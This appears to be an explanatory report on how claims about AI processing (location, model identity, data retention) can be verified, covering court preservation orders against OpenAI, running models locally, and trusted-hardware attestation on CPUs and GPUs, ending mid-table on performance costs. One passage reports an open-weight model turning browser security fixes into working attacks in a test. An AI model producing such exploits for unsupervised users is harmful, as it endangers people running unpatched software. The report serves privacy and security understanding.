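# Verifiable claims about where AI computation happens and what data it touches

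## Claims about AI processing and what counts as checking them

When someone uses an AI system over the internet, the work happens on somebody else's machines, usually in a data centre. The company makes claims about that work, for example that the request stayed in Europe, that no employee can read it, or that the advertised model wrote the answer. Governments have the same difficulty when they want to know whether an exported chip is still in the country its buyer named, or whether a rival state is training a model it agreed not to train. Verification of AI processing is the attempt to supply evidence that outsiders can examine for such claims. It borrows from cryptography, computer security and auditing, and in its more ambitious forms from arms control.

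The prover is the party that makes a claim about its computation, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The operator is whoever owns or runs the machine. The prover and operator are often the same company, but a start-up may sell a health chatbot that runs on servers rented from a large cloud firm. In that case the start-up makes the claims, while the cloud firm's staff have physical access to the machines.

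The term "verifiable claims" comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines them as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are true. AI companies had by then published many nonbinding ethics principles, and the report proposed ways to let others check the companies' conduct, from outside audits to secure chips. It uses "verify" loosely, to cover evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true but usually falls short of mathematical proof.

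### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about where a computation ran, such as on the user's own phone, in a data centre in Frankfurt, or on a chip that has not left Taiwan. These are claims about physical objects, and a program cannot directly detect which country it is running in.

Other claims concern which software and which model ran. A model here means a particular set of weights, the numbers set by training. A provider could substitute a cheaper model at busy hours, and users could seldom detect the change from the wording of the answers.

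A provider may also make claims about what data its model used. During inference, when a trained model answers a request, this data includes the user's words and whatever the provider adds, such as earlier chats, a user profile or hidden instructions. During training, it is the texts and images the model learns from. Claims about training data are already the subject of large lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, describe the dispute as being about how the two companies built their technology from millions of news articles.

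The hardest claims to check are about what did not happen after a request was processed, such as that nobody stored it, no employee read it, and the company did not train its next model on it. A good record can show that a chip was in Frankfurt at noon, but no record can show that a copy of a chat does not exist, because copying leaves no mark on the original and the promise has no end date. The usual technical answer is to replace the negative claim with a positive one about software. If an outsider can establish exactly which program handled the request, and that program has no instruction to save anything and gives staff no access, then nobody stored or read the request through that program. Much of the technical work is therefore about identifying software, even where users care only about privacy.

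### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm turns any input, from a one-line note to the weights of a large model, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who has the hash of a program that experts reviewed can therefore check whether another copy is the same program without reading the code. A matching hash does not show that the program is good or that a distant server is running it.

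A valid digital signature shows that someone holding a particular private key signed exactly this message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a linked public key. Signing combines the private key with the hash of the message to produce a number, which anyone can check against the message and the public key. The check fails if someone altered the message or signed it with a different key. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, and someone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

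The verifier must also establish whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation the verifier already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given name. On every visit to a secure site, the browser checks the signature on the site's certificate, then the certificate of the authority that signed it, and so on up to one of a short list of root authorities whose keys came with the browser or operating system. Every such chain ends at a key the verifier accepts without further proof.

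Many of the newer AI privacy claims rely on trusted hardware, which also uses hashes and signatures, but with a chain of trust that ends at the chip maker. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how the hardware hashes all the software inside a protected area and signs the result with a built-in key. The user's device checks the signature before sending any data.

### How much trust each kind of evidence leaves

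A promise in a published policy requires the most trust, because the user has only the provider's word, subject to exceptions that few users read. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) commits the company to permanently erasing deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. A provider can also use a policy against the person who relied on it. In August 2026, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that a user could not sue over disclosure of her prompts because she had accepted terms stating that the company might disclose them to third parties.

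Contracts add a penalty for breaking a promise about data. OpenAI offers business customers a Zero Data Retention agreement, which bars it from logging their prompts or the model's answers, and a customer who discovered a breach could go to court. But breaches are hard to discover, because unless the contract also grants a right to audit, the customer can see no more of the servers than the public can.

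An auditor's report provides a check by someone other than the provider. The reader must still trust the auditor, and the report supports claims only about the systems and period it covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of arrangements in which the audited company pays the auditor. For developers of the most capable models, it proposes rigorous third-party verification of their safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It sets out four assurance levels and recommends the first as a baseline. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to press for outside audits of the leading labs.

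Inspection lets the verifier examine a system directly instead of relying on an intermediary. Even so, inspectors usually depend on the inspected party to tell them what exists and to give them the means of searching it. In the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI provided machines on which the newspaper's side could review data, and in 2024 the Times accused it of destroying some of that data. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to one machine's set-up, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive but lost no actual data. O'Brien and Noveck report that in July 2026 the news publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, and that a lawyer for eight of the newspapers said it had spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs. These are accusations by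 one side, but the publishers still could not establish for themselves what the data contained, even with the backing of a federal court, which most verifiers are unlikely to have.

Technical proof needs the least trust in the provider because the verifier's own device can check a signature or a mathematical proof, and in some designs it does so on every request. But some trust is still needed. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that protected hardware areas "just shift who needs to be trusted" from the cloud provider to whichever company designed the protection (Intel, AMD, Apple, Google or NVIDIA).

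This ranking of evidence holds only for one claim at a time. A technical proof may be excellent evidence of which program ran without showing what happened to the answer after it left the protected machine. The strongest kind of evidence also doesn't replace the weaker ones, because a hash identifies a program but someone still has to read the program and report honestly on what it does. Nearly all users rely on an auditor or a volunteer researcher for that.

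### A medical question

Suppose a woman finds a lump in her neck and types a question about it into a cloud assistant on her phone, naming a drug she takes. The table lists claims a consumer service might make to her. The claims about deletion and training are based on what OpenAI tells its consumer users.

| What the provider claims | Kind of claim | Whom she must believe |
|---|---|---|
| The connection leads to the provider's servers and nobody on the way can read it | Where | The certificate authority and the makers of her phone's software |
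| The question stays in European data centres | Where | The provider and the data-centre operator |
| The advertised model writes the answer | Which software and model | The provider |
| Only this chat goes into the model, with no advertising profile or outside records | What went in | The provider and any partner that supplies it with data |
| Deleted chats disappear within 30 days | Afterwards: storage | The provider, the engineers who run its backups, and every court that can order otherwise |
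| Staff cannot read chats except in rare cases | Afterwards: staff access | The provider, its contractors, and whoever grants access to the logs |
| Chats do not train future models if she opts out | Afterwards: reuse | The provider, and any later owner of the data |

The woman's phone can check the connection in a fraction of a second, but for everything else she has a policy promise. If somebody disputes that promise, she can't judge who is right. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Her phone would look the same whether or not the allegation is true.

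### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A provider can sincerely promise to delete user data and still fail to do so. In January 2025 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company keep all of ChatGPT's output logs, arguing that they might contain evidence of copying. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May she had no assurance that it had done so or would. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

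OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider her preservation order. Her order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), records the company's argument that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the few it had destroyed could not materially help the plaintiffs. She denied the request for the time being. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, she thought it too early to weigh the burden of preservation against its value. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 27 May she stressed that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public.

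OpenAI said the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used its API without a zero-retention agreement. If one of these users deleted a medical question that June, it would have disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access.

The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The two sides negotiated the terms, and Wang approved them on 9 October in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about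 ninety listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the requests originate. The agreement sets no date for erasing the older material, and the lawsuit continues. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the start of November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

OpenAI has said that it would not turn over the specially preserved chats, but it has had to disclose many of its other records. It says it complied with an order for 20 million conversations after losing an appeal, and that it first tried to remove or mask personal details. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

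OpenAI opposed the preservation order at every stage, and its policy had always contained an exception for legal duties, so strictly speaking it broke no promise. Yet for 136 days, the statement most users would have remembered, that deleted chats go away, was untrue for most of them. Other companies can face similar orders. In July 2026, a federal judge in California told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs of its Claude models in a case about song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Insolvency can also undermine privacy promises. In November 2026, chat logs from 20 million users of the chatbot company Character.AI entered a bankruptcy sale, according to *AI Weekly*, published by the privacy group EPIC. In the same piece, an EPIC lawyer described bankruptcy as a "get out of all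 your privacy obligations free of charge" situation.

The 2025 order did not cover two groups of OpenAI's customers. Enterprise customers were exempt because Judge Wang clarified that she had not meant to include them, and another judge might decide otherwise. Zero-retention customers were exempt, according to OpenAI, because the company had stored nothing of theirs that it could preserve. This is much stronger protection, although only a contract assures those customers that the logs are empty. While fighting the demand for 20 million chats, OpenAI wrote that its long-term plans included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* interprets this as processing inside protected hardware that OpenAI itself could not read, which would leave the company with no readable chats to hand over.

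## Running the model on the user's own device

The woman with the lump in her neck could avoid relying on most of those promises by running a model on her own laptop. No provider would then hold a log that a court could order it to keep, and no contractor could read her chat. But she needs a model small enough to run on the laptop and good enough to answer her question, and she needs to know that the software around it keeps her question on the machine.

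### What happens on the device

The user first downloads the model's weights, which come as one or more large files, and a program that can run them. Models whose developers allow this are called open-weight models. If the developer also publishes a hash of the files, the user can check her copy against it to confirm which model she is running. Customers of an ordinary cloud service can't check the model this way.

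When she types her question, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It passes the numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights at each one, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds, all of which run on the laptop's own processor and memory without a network. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the company's new open-weight model, running on a MacBook Pro in airplane mode during a flight, built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

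Memory is the main constraint. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 GB just to hold them. Most people who run models at home therefore use quantized copies, which round the weights to fewer bits and lose some accuracy. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a maker of tools for local models, lists the memory requirements of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B as 56 GB at full precision, 16 to 19 GB at four bits per weight and 7 to 8 GB at one bit.

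Speed depends largely on how fast the machine can read its memory, because the program has to read every weight it uses for each token. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an older 70-billion-weight model at four bits reads about 40 GB per token, so it produces only 8 to 12 tokens a second on a top MacBook Pro. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs only a fraction of the weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses about 5 billion for each token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

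### Checking that nothing leaves

The simplest check is to put the device in airplane mode. If the model still answers, its weights are on the device and the computation happened there. But the test doesn't show what the app does once it reconnects. The app could save the question and upload it later, perhaps in a crash report or a synced copy of the chat history. It could also use a large cloud model whenever it can reach one and a small local model otherwise, so passing the test doesn't show that the product normally runs locally.

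While a device is online, a firewall program on it or the home router can list which servers it contacts, when, and how much it sends. If a machine that does little else exchanges no traffic for an hour while the model answers questions, that is good evidence that the model runs locally. But most devices fetch mail, back up photos and check for updates all day. Encryption hides the content of nearly all this traffic, leaving only destinations and sizes visible, so a typed medical question of a few hundred bytes could easily be missed. A monitor on the laptop also relies on what the operating system reports to it, and a home router cannot detect what a phone sends over the mobile network.

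Her words also pass through software that has nothing to do with the model, such as a third-party keyboard, a browser extension or a backup service. This software runs on an operating system that, on most phones and laptops, outsiders cannot fully inspect. She also had to trust all of this when she used a cloud assistant, so running the model locally reduces the number of parties she relies on but does not eliminate them.

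Leaks through web search are easier to overlook. Small models store fewer facts than large ones, and Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling 2 Mini makes up for this by using search and other tools. With search switched on, a model that runs entirely on her laptop might still send her symptom and the name of her drug to a search engine.

### When the device hands a request to the cloud

Many people who use "on-device" AI use a hybrid of local and cloud processing. Apple says that Apple Intelligence models run on the device when possible and that complex requests go to Private Cloud Compute, its private AI cloud. Whether that cloud protects a request is a separate question from whether the user knows the request went there.

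Combining local and cloud models makes economic sense. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) simulated a router that sends each query to either a small local model or a large cloud one. Compared with using the cloud for everything, it cut energy, computation and cost by 60 to 80%, and a router that chose correctly only 80% of the time kept most of the gain. But such a router sorts queries by difficulty, which has little to do with how private they are. A question about how a particular drug might affect a lump in the neck could easily be hard enough to be sent to the cloud.

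On Apple devices, a setting under Privacy & Security logs requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, and the user can export the log as a file to check them afterwards. According to Apple, the log also lists requests to ChatGPT if the user has enabled that extension. On a Mac, the exported report covers the last 15 minutes by default, but the user can change this to seven days. Apple warns that the report may be empty if the device has sent nothing since the user changed that setting. With the default setting, a user who checks in the evening will not see a request sent that morning.

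heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* said that the log had stayed empty for many users and that the reason was unclear. Everyone who checked at the news site 9to5Mac also found an empty log, and the site took this to mean that the features ran on the device or that its staff seldom used them. That is probably right, but a fault in the logging would also leave the log empty. Apple's software both sends the requests and writes the log, so the log can show people who trust Apple what their phones did but is of little use to anyone who doubts Apple.

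### How good local models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the latest estimate of the lag specifically for consumer hardware. It found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG released a 32-billion-weight model in July 2025 that scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

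Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months as of October. Few people could run the largest open-weight models at home. The larger version of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, needs 397 GB even in its most compressed form and 4.9 TB uncompressed. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that runs a 1.5 TB model in 25 GB of memory, but slowly.

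Epoch AI's caution about tuning has some support. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers, and the lead of closed models over open ones grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed which tasks the index contains, so the private questions and answers may not fully explain the increase.

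Small models do poorly on the new index. The table draws on that announcement and on two later ones from Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) and an article on MiniCPM5-15B (2026). The memory figure for MiniCPM5 is calculated from its 15 billion weights.

| Model | Where it runs | Memory for the weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
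| MiniCPM5-15B | Laptop | About 8 GB at four bits | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Laptop | About 20 GB | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Laptop or gaming card | 16–19 GB at four bits | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's cloud | Not public | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (leader in October 2026) | Anthropic's cloud | Not public | 58 |

Points on this index don't convert into months. A laptop owner may also get slightly lower performance than the table suggests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* notes that Artificial Analysis tests full-precision copies in data centres, and estimates that four-bit versions typically score one to three points lower on the previous index. On that index, the same article found that the best model a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run went from 10 points in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory had not changed.

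The new index leans towards long jobs such as coding and scientific work on a computer. Small models come much closer on single questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than a million queries, about half of them real ChatGPT prompts, through models that were current in October 2025. The best single local model, gpt-oss-120B, handled 71.4% of them successfully, and a 4-billion-weight model handled 49.6%. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% assumes somebody picks the best local model for each query, which a user can't do in advance. For the chat prompts, an answer counted as successful if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from a large open-weight model, so this part of the study did not compare local answers with those of the best closed models.

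People who use local models for work report both progress and problems. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a 17 GB copy of the model on a laptop and a desktop. At its default setting, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle and generated about 22,000 tokens of reasoning. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) says a professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months at his small software company. He still doesn't trust the local model unsupervised, because it invents things and gets stuck in endless loops, most often when he shrinks it to fit a consumer card.

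For a medical question, factual reliability matters more than coding skill. On a test by Artificial Analysis that rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones, MiniCPM5 scored −2 and Qwen3.8 27B scored −6. The woman's laptop may give her a sensible general answer, but she would be unwise to rely on it for the side effects of a less common drug.

### Proving it to somebody else

The checks so far let users convince themselves. Suppose a clinic runs a local model and tells patients that their records never leave the building. The clinic's technician can satisfy himself by unplugging the network cable. The patients, the data-protection regulator and the hospital that shares records with the clinic learn nothing from this, because they weren't there and the text of an answer doesn't show which machine produced it.

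The clinic could share its traffic logs, but it controls the machines that write them and could edit them. It could also invite an inspector to watch, but the inspector would see only what one computer did during the visit. Neither would reveal whether a second computer was sending the same records to a cloud service. The clinic is both prover and operator, as the first section uses those terms, and a local run gives an outside verifier nothing to check. The verifier would need evidence signed with a key the clinic doesn't control, which trusted hardware is meant to provide.

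### Oversight without a provider

The privacy appeal of running a model on the user's own device is that no provider is involved, which also means that no company can withdraw the model from its users.

The absence of a cloud provider also worries people who want someone to watch for misuse. A provider can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault in the model for everyone at once, and keep records that help an investigator. Once people have the weights on their own machines, the developer can do none of this, and it cannot recall the copies. *Open-weight models* reports an Epoch AI test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is probably too large for most laptops, but an attacker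 who can pay for servers can also run it without a model provider's supervision.

The only remaining check comes before release. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab initially offered a larger model only through its own service. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says the company would publish the model's weights after outside experts finished testing its safety. These experts get one chance to find problems, and they have to anticipate what users, who are free to retrain the model, will do with it.

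How much this matters depends on how long dangerous abilities stay in the cloud. If Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds, an ability that providers can supervise today will run unsupervised on a gaming PC within about a year. Judging by the new index scores, the delay may be longer for long and difficult jobs, which are also the ones a hybrid product would send to the cloud. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare other safeguards, but a rule that depends on providers watching their users will stop working for each ability once that ability can run on home computers.

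## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Trusted hardware can supply the evidence that the clinic lacked, because it signs with a key that the chip maker controls and that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. This matters even more for cloud services, which still run the strongest models. If the woman with the lump in her neck uses one, her phone can request a signed statement of which software the server is running and check it before sending her question.

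### Memory the operator cannot read

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. The hypervisor, the program that creates them and divides the hardware among them, can ordinarily read all their memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks this access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts its private data on the way to memory. Staff who copy that memory get only encrypted data.

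Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer confidential virtual machines, based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, run ordinary operating systems without changes. This makes them practical for AI services, but it also puts a whole operating system inside the protected area, where a flaw could expose the user's data.

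Besides encryption, the user needs remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running on it. Encryption alone doesn't show the user what that software is. A provider could load a program that copies every question to an advertiser, and the processor would protect that program just as well.

### One request, step by step

The process begins before the woman types anything. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor's security module hashes the first software to load, a small firmware program. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system, the kernel, before starting it, and later components can follow the same pattern down to the program that runs the model. Each hash goes into a register, a small protected store, by a fixed rule:

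new value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

If the register starts at zero, loading firmware F and then kernel K leaves it holding hash(hash(0, hash(F)), hash(K)). Changing one byte of either program or loading them in a different order gives a different final value. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of its own loading. Anyone who has the hashes of the genuine components can repeat the calculation and compare the results. TDX spreads the record over several registers. According to the vendor enclaive's documentation, *Attestation Report*, one register records configuration data and another records the kernel with its start-up settings.

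When the phone connects, it sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The virtual machine, which generated a pair of keys at start-up, hashes the nonce together with its public key and places the result in the report. TDX leaves 64 bytes of the report free for such data, according to IETF's draft standard *TDX EAT profile* (2024). The processor adds the measurements and its security firmware's version numbers. Finally, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a small Intel program in a separate protected area confirms that the report came from the same machine, then signs it with a private key whose certificates lead back to Intel.

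The phone now has several things to check:

- **The signature.** The phone follows the certificates to Intel's root key, which shows that the report came from a genuine Intel processor.
- **The measurement.** A genuine processor will sign a report about any software, so the phone compares the measurement with the published value for the program it expects.
- **The firmware version.** A processor with a known security hole still produces valid signatures. The version number lets the phone refuse it.
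- **The nonce.** Without a fresh random number, the operator could install altered software and keep sending a report it had recorded the day before.
- **The public key.** Without this, the operator could pass on a real report from an honest machine, substitute its own key, and read whatever the phone encrypted with it.

If every check passes, the phone and the virtual machine each combine their own private key with the other's public key to derive the same secret session key. The phone encrypts the question with that key before sending it, so the operator's routers cannot decrypt the text they carry.

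Real systems may simplify this procedure to save time. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype of a private AI cloud that uses commercially available hardware. Its server sends the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, which returns a signed token valid for five minutes. The nonce comes from Intel's service instead of the phone, and a gateway can give the same token to many users, so each user relies on the expiry time to know the token is recent. The prototype's client also accepts processors that Intel lists as out of date. Refusing them would be safer, but the service could then go down whenever the operator was slow to install an Intel update.

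All of this protects the woman only if the software on her phone makes the checks, and that software will probably come from the same company whose servers it is supposed to check. An outside researcher can test whether the app withholds a question when a check fails, but few users could.

### Extending the guarantee to AI chips

Large models run on GPUs or similar chips because ordinary processors are too slow. The PCIe link between processor and GPU lies outside the area that TDX or SEV-SNP protects, and the GPU must have the data unencrypted to compute with it. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode.

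NVIDIA publishes few details about its GPUs' confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out the design from patents, driver code and experiments. In this mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host computer from most of the GPU's controls and from a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. To test the firewall, the team read the whole control area of two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. About 8% of the fields returned values in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode, where almost all the others returned zero.

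Data passes between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on secret keys at start-up. Each encrypts private data before putting it in the buffer, so a host that copies the buffer gets only encrypted data.

According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, because its designers considered it highly impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and tap the connections inside. *OpenPcc* describes the same memory as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues give the more detailed account. Sources also disagree about the newer Blackwell generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes Blackwell's memory as protected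 only by a firewall. The host's software should be unable to read the memory in either case, so encryption matters mainly against an attacker with laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip.

The GPU produces an attestation report of its own. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of certificates connects the key that signs the report to NVIDIA's root. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks this chain and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values from NVIDIA. The GPU only loads firmware signed by NVIDIA, but an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The attestation report lets the user reject that version.

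The user also needs to know that the attested GPU is the one working on her question. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, bases this trust on the processor. The processor's report can cover all the software in the virtual machine, including the driver and the program that checks the GPU. The driver holds the keys to the encrypted link, so only the GPU that took part in the key exchange can read the data sent over it. A user who trusts the measured software can therefore rely on it to check the GPU. In *OpenPcc*, Intel's service checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU and issues one token covering both, so the client can also see the GPU's model and whether its debugging interface is off. In both designs, the user has to trust NVIDIA as well as the maker of the processor.

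The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this traffic, and their multi-GPU mode instead gives one customer the whole connected group. Blackwell GPUs do encrypt it, and Yin and Wang ran separate confidential customers side by side on one server with eight B300 GPUs. But the operator still controls the software that manages the switches between the GPUs and the routes that software had programmed, and they found that a customer could not attest either.

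NVIDIA says that its next platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system was still a challenge, according to the description of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference held in June.

Google runs its private AI cloud, Private AI Compute, on its own AI chips, called TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the service's processors use an AMD-based TEE. For TPUs from the Trillium generation onward, Google claims "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". It says that these machines run only attested software, that administrators cannot get into that software, and that the machines attest one another before exchanging user data.

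Google designs the TPU, runs the service and vouches for the hardware, so for this part of the chain users have to trust the company they are trying to check. *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism of Apple's servers. A provider that uses Intel and NVIDIA chips would need a chip maker's help, or a flaw in its product, to forge the evidence.

### Protecting the user's data and the model's weights

The same hardware can keep a user's question and the answer private and protect the model owner's weights from being copied. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a reference design for this. In the design, a cloud firm runs the machines, and the user, the model's owner and the cloud firm don't have to trust each other with their secrets. A service can also offer either protection without the other.

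To protect the user's data, her device must encrypt the question so that only the TEE can decrypt it. In a weaker arrangement, the provider's ordinary servers decrypt the question and pass it to the TEE. This can still protect the model's weights, but the provider can read everything the user types, so a company that advertises "confidential computing" may be protecting only its own model. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial product, Model Vault Encrypted, that ties the encryption key to the attestation evidence so that a customer can check it before sending any data.

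To protect the weights, a key server takes the place of the phone:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The TEE starts, copies in the encrypted weights, and sends the key server an attestation report that contains a temporary public key.
3. The key server checks the report. If the measurement belongs to an approved program, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
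4. The TEE recovers the decryption key and unlocks the weights inside protected memory.

A thief who copies the stored files gets only encrypted data. An employee who loads the files into a modified program gets no key, because the measurement no longer matches. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program, or an attacker could start a version with a known flaw and still receive the key.

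Security depends largely on who controls the key server. A cloud firm's built-in key service is the easiest to use, but anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account could change the rule that decides who gets the key. The cloud firm might also be able to bypass the rule. The owner can instead run a key server on its own machines, but must then build and defend it. A third option is to put the key server inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are meant to withstand theft by leading state-backed hackers. This option is difficult to build, partly because some confidential virtual machines have no permanent storage for a key.

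Everyone who relies on the protected program needs to be able to inspect it. If the model's owner and the cloud firm share the source code only with each other, both can look for leaks, but the user cannot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a general-purpose loader that contains none of the model owner's secrets, which makes it easier to publish. But the same loader can run many models, so its measurement alone does not show which model answered a user's question.

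### What it costs

Providers are unlikely to offer this protection widely if it halves the output of their most expensive machines. *OpenPcc* measured the slowdown on a server with a TDX-capable Intel Xeon processor and one H100 GPU, running Meta's Llama-3 8B. It compared the full system with the same service running without TDX or the GPU's confidential mode. The tests used prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens, answers of 128 tokens, and batches of up to 64 requests. Each result was the median of 50 measurements.

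A complete attestation took 2.03 seconds once the system had warmed up, while the client's own checks took 1.53 milliseconds. An attestation token lasts five minutes, long enough for the server to answer about 200 requests in sequence, so attestation adds an average of roughly 10 milliseconds per request. The wait for the first token of the answer grew by a median of 6.73%, and the speed of the remaining tokens fell by a median of 3.78%. The worst result was a 28.9% longer wait for a single short prompt, because fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time when the GPU has little work to do.

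Other teams tested larger models and newer chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's Anonym, used a rented H100 on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies are confidential-computing vendors.

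| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenPcc* | One H100, Llama-3 8B | 3.8% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% |
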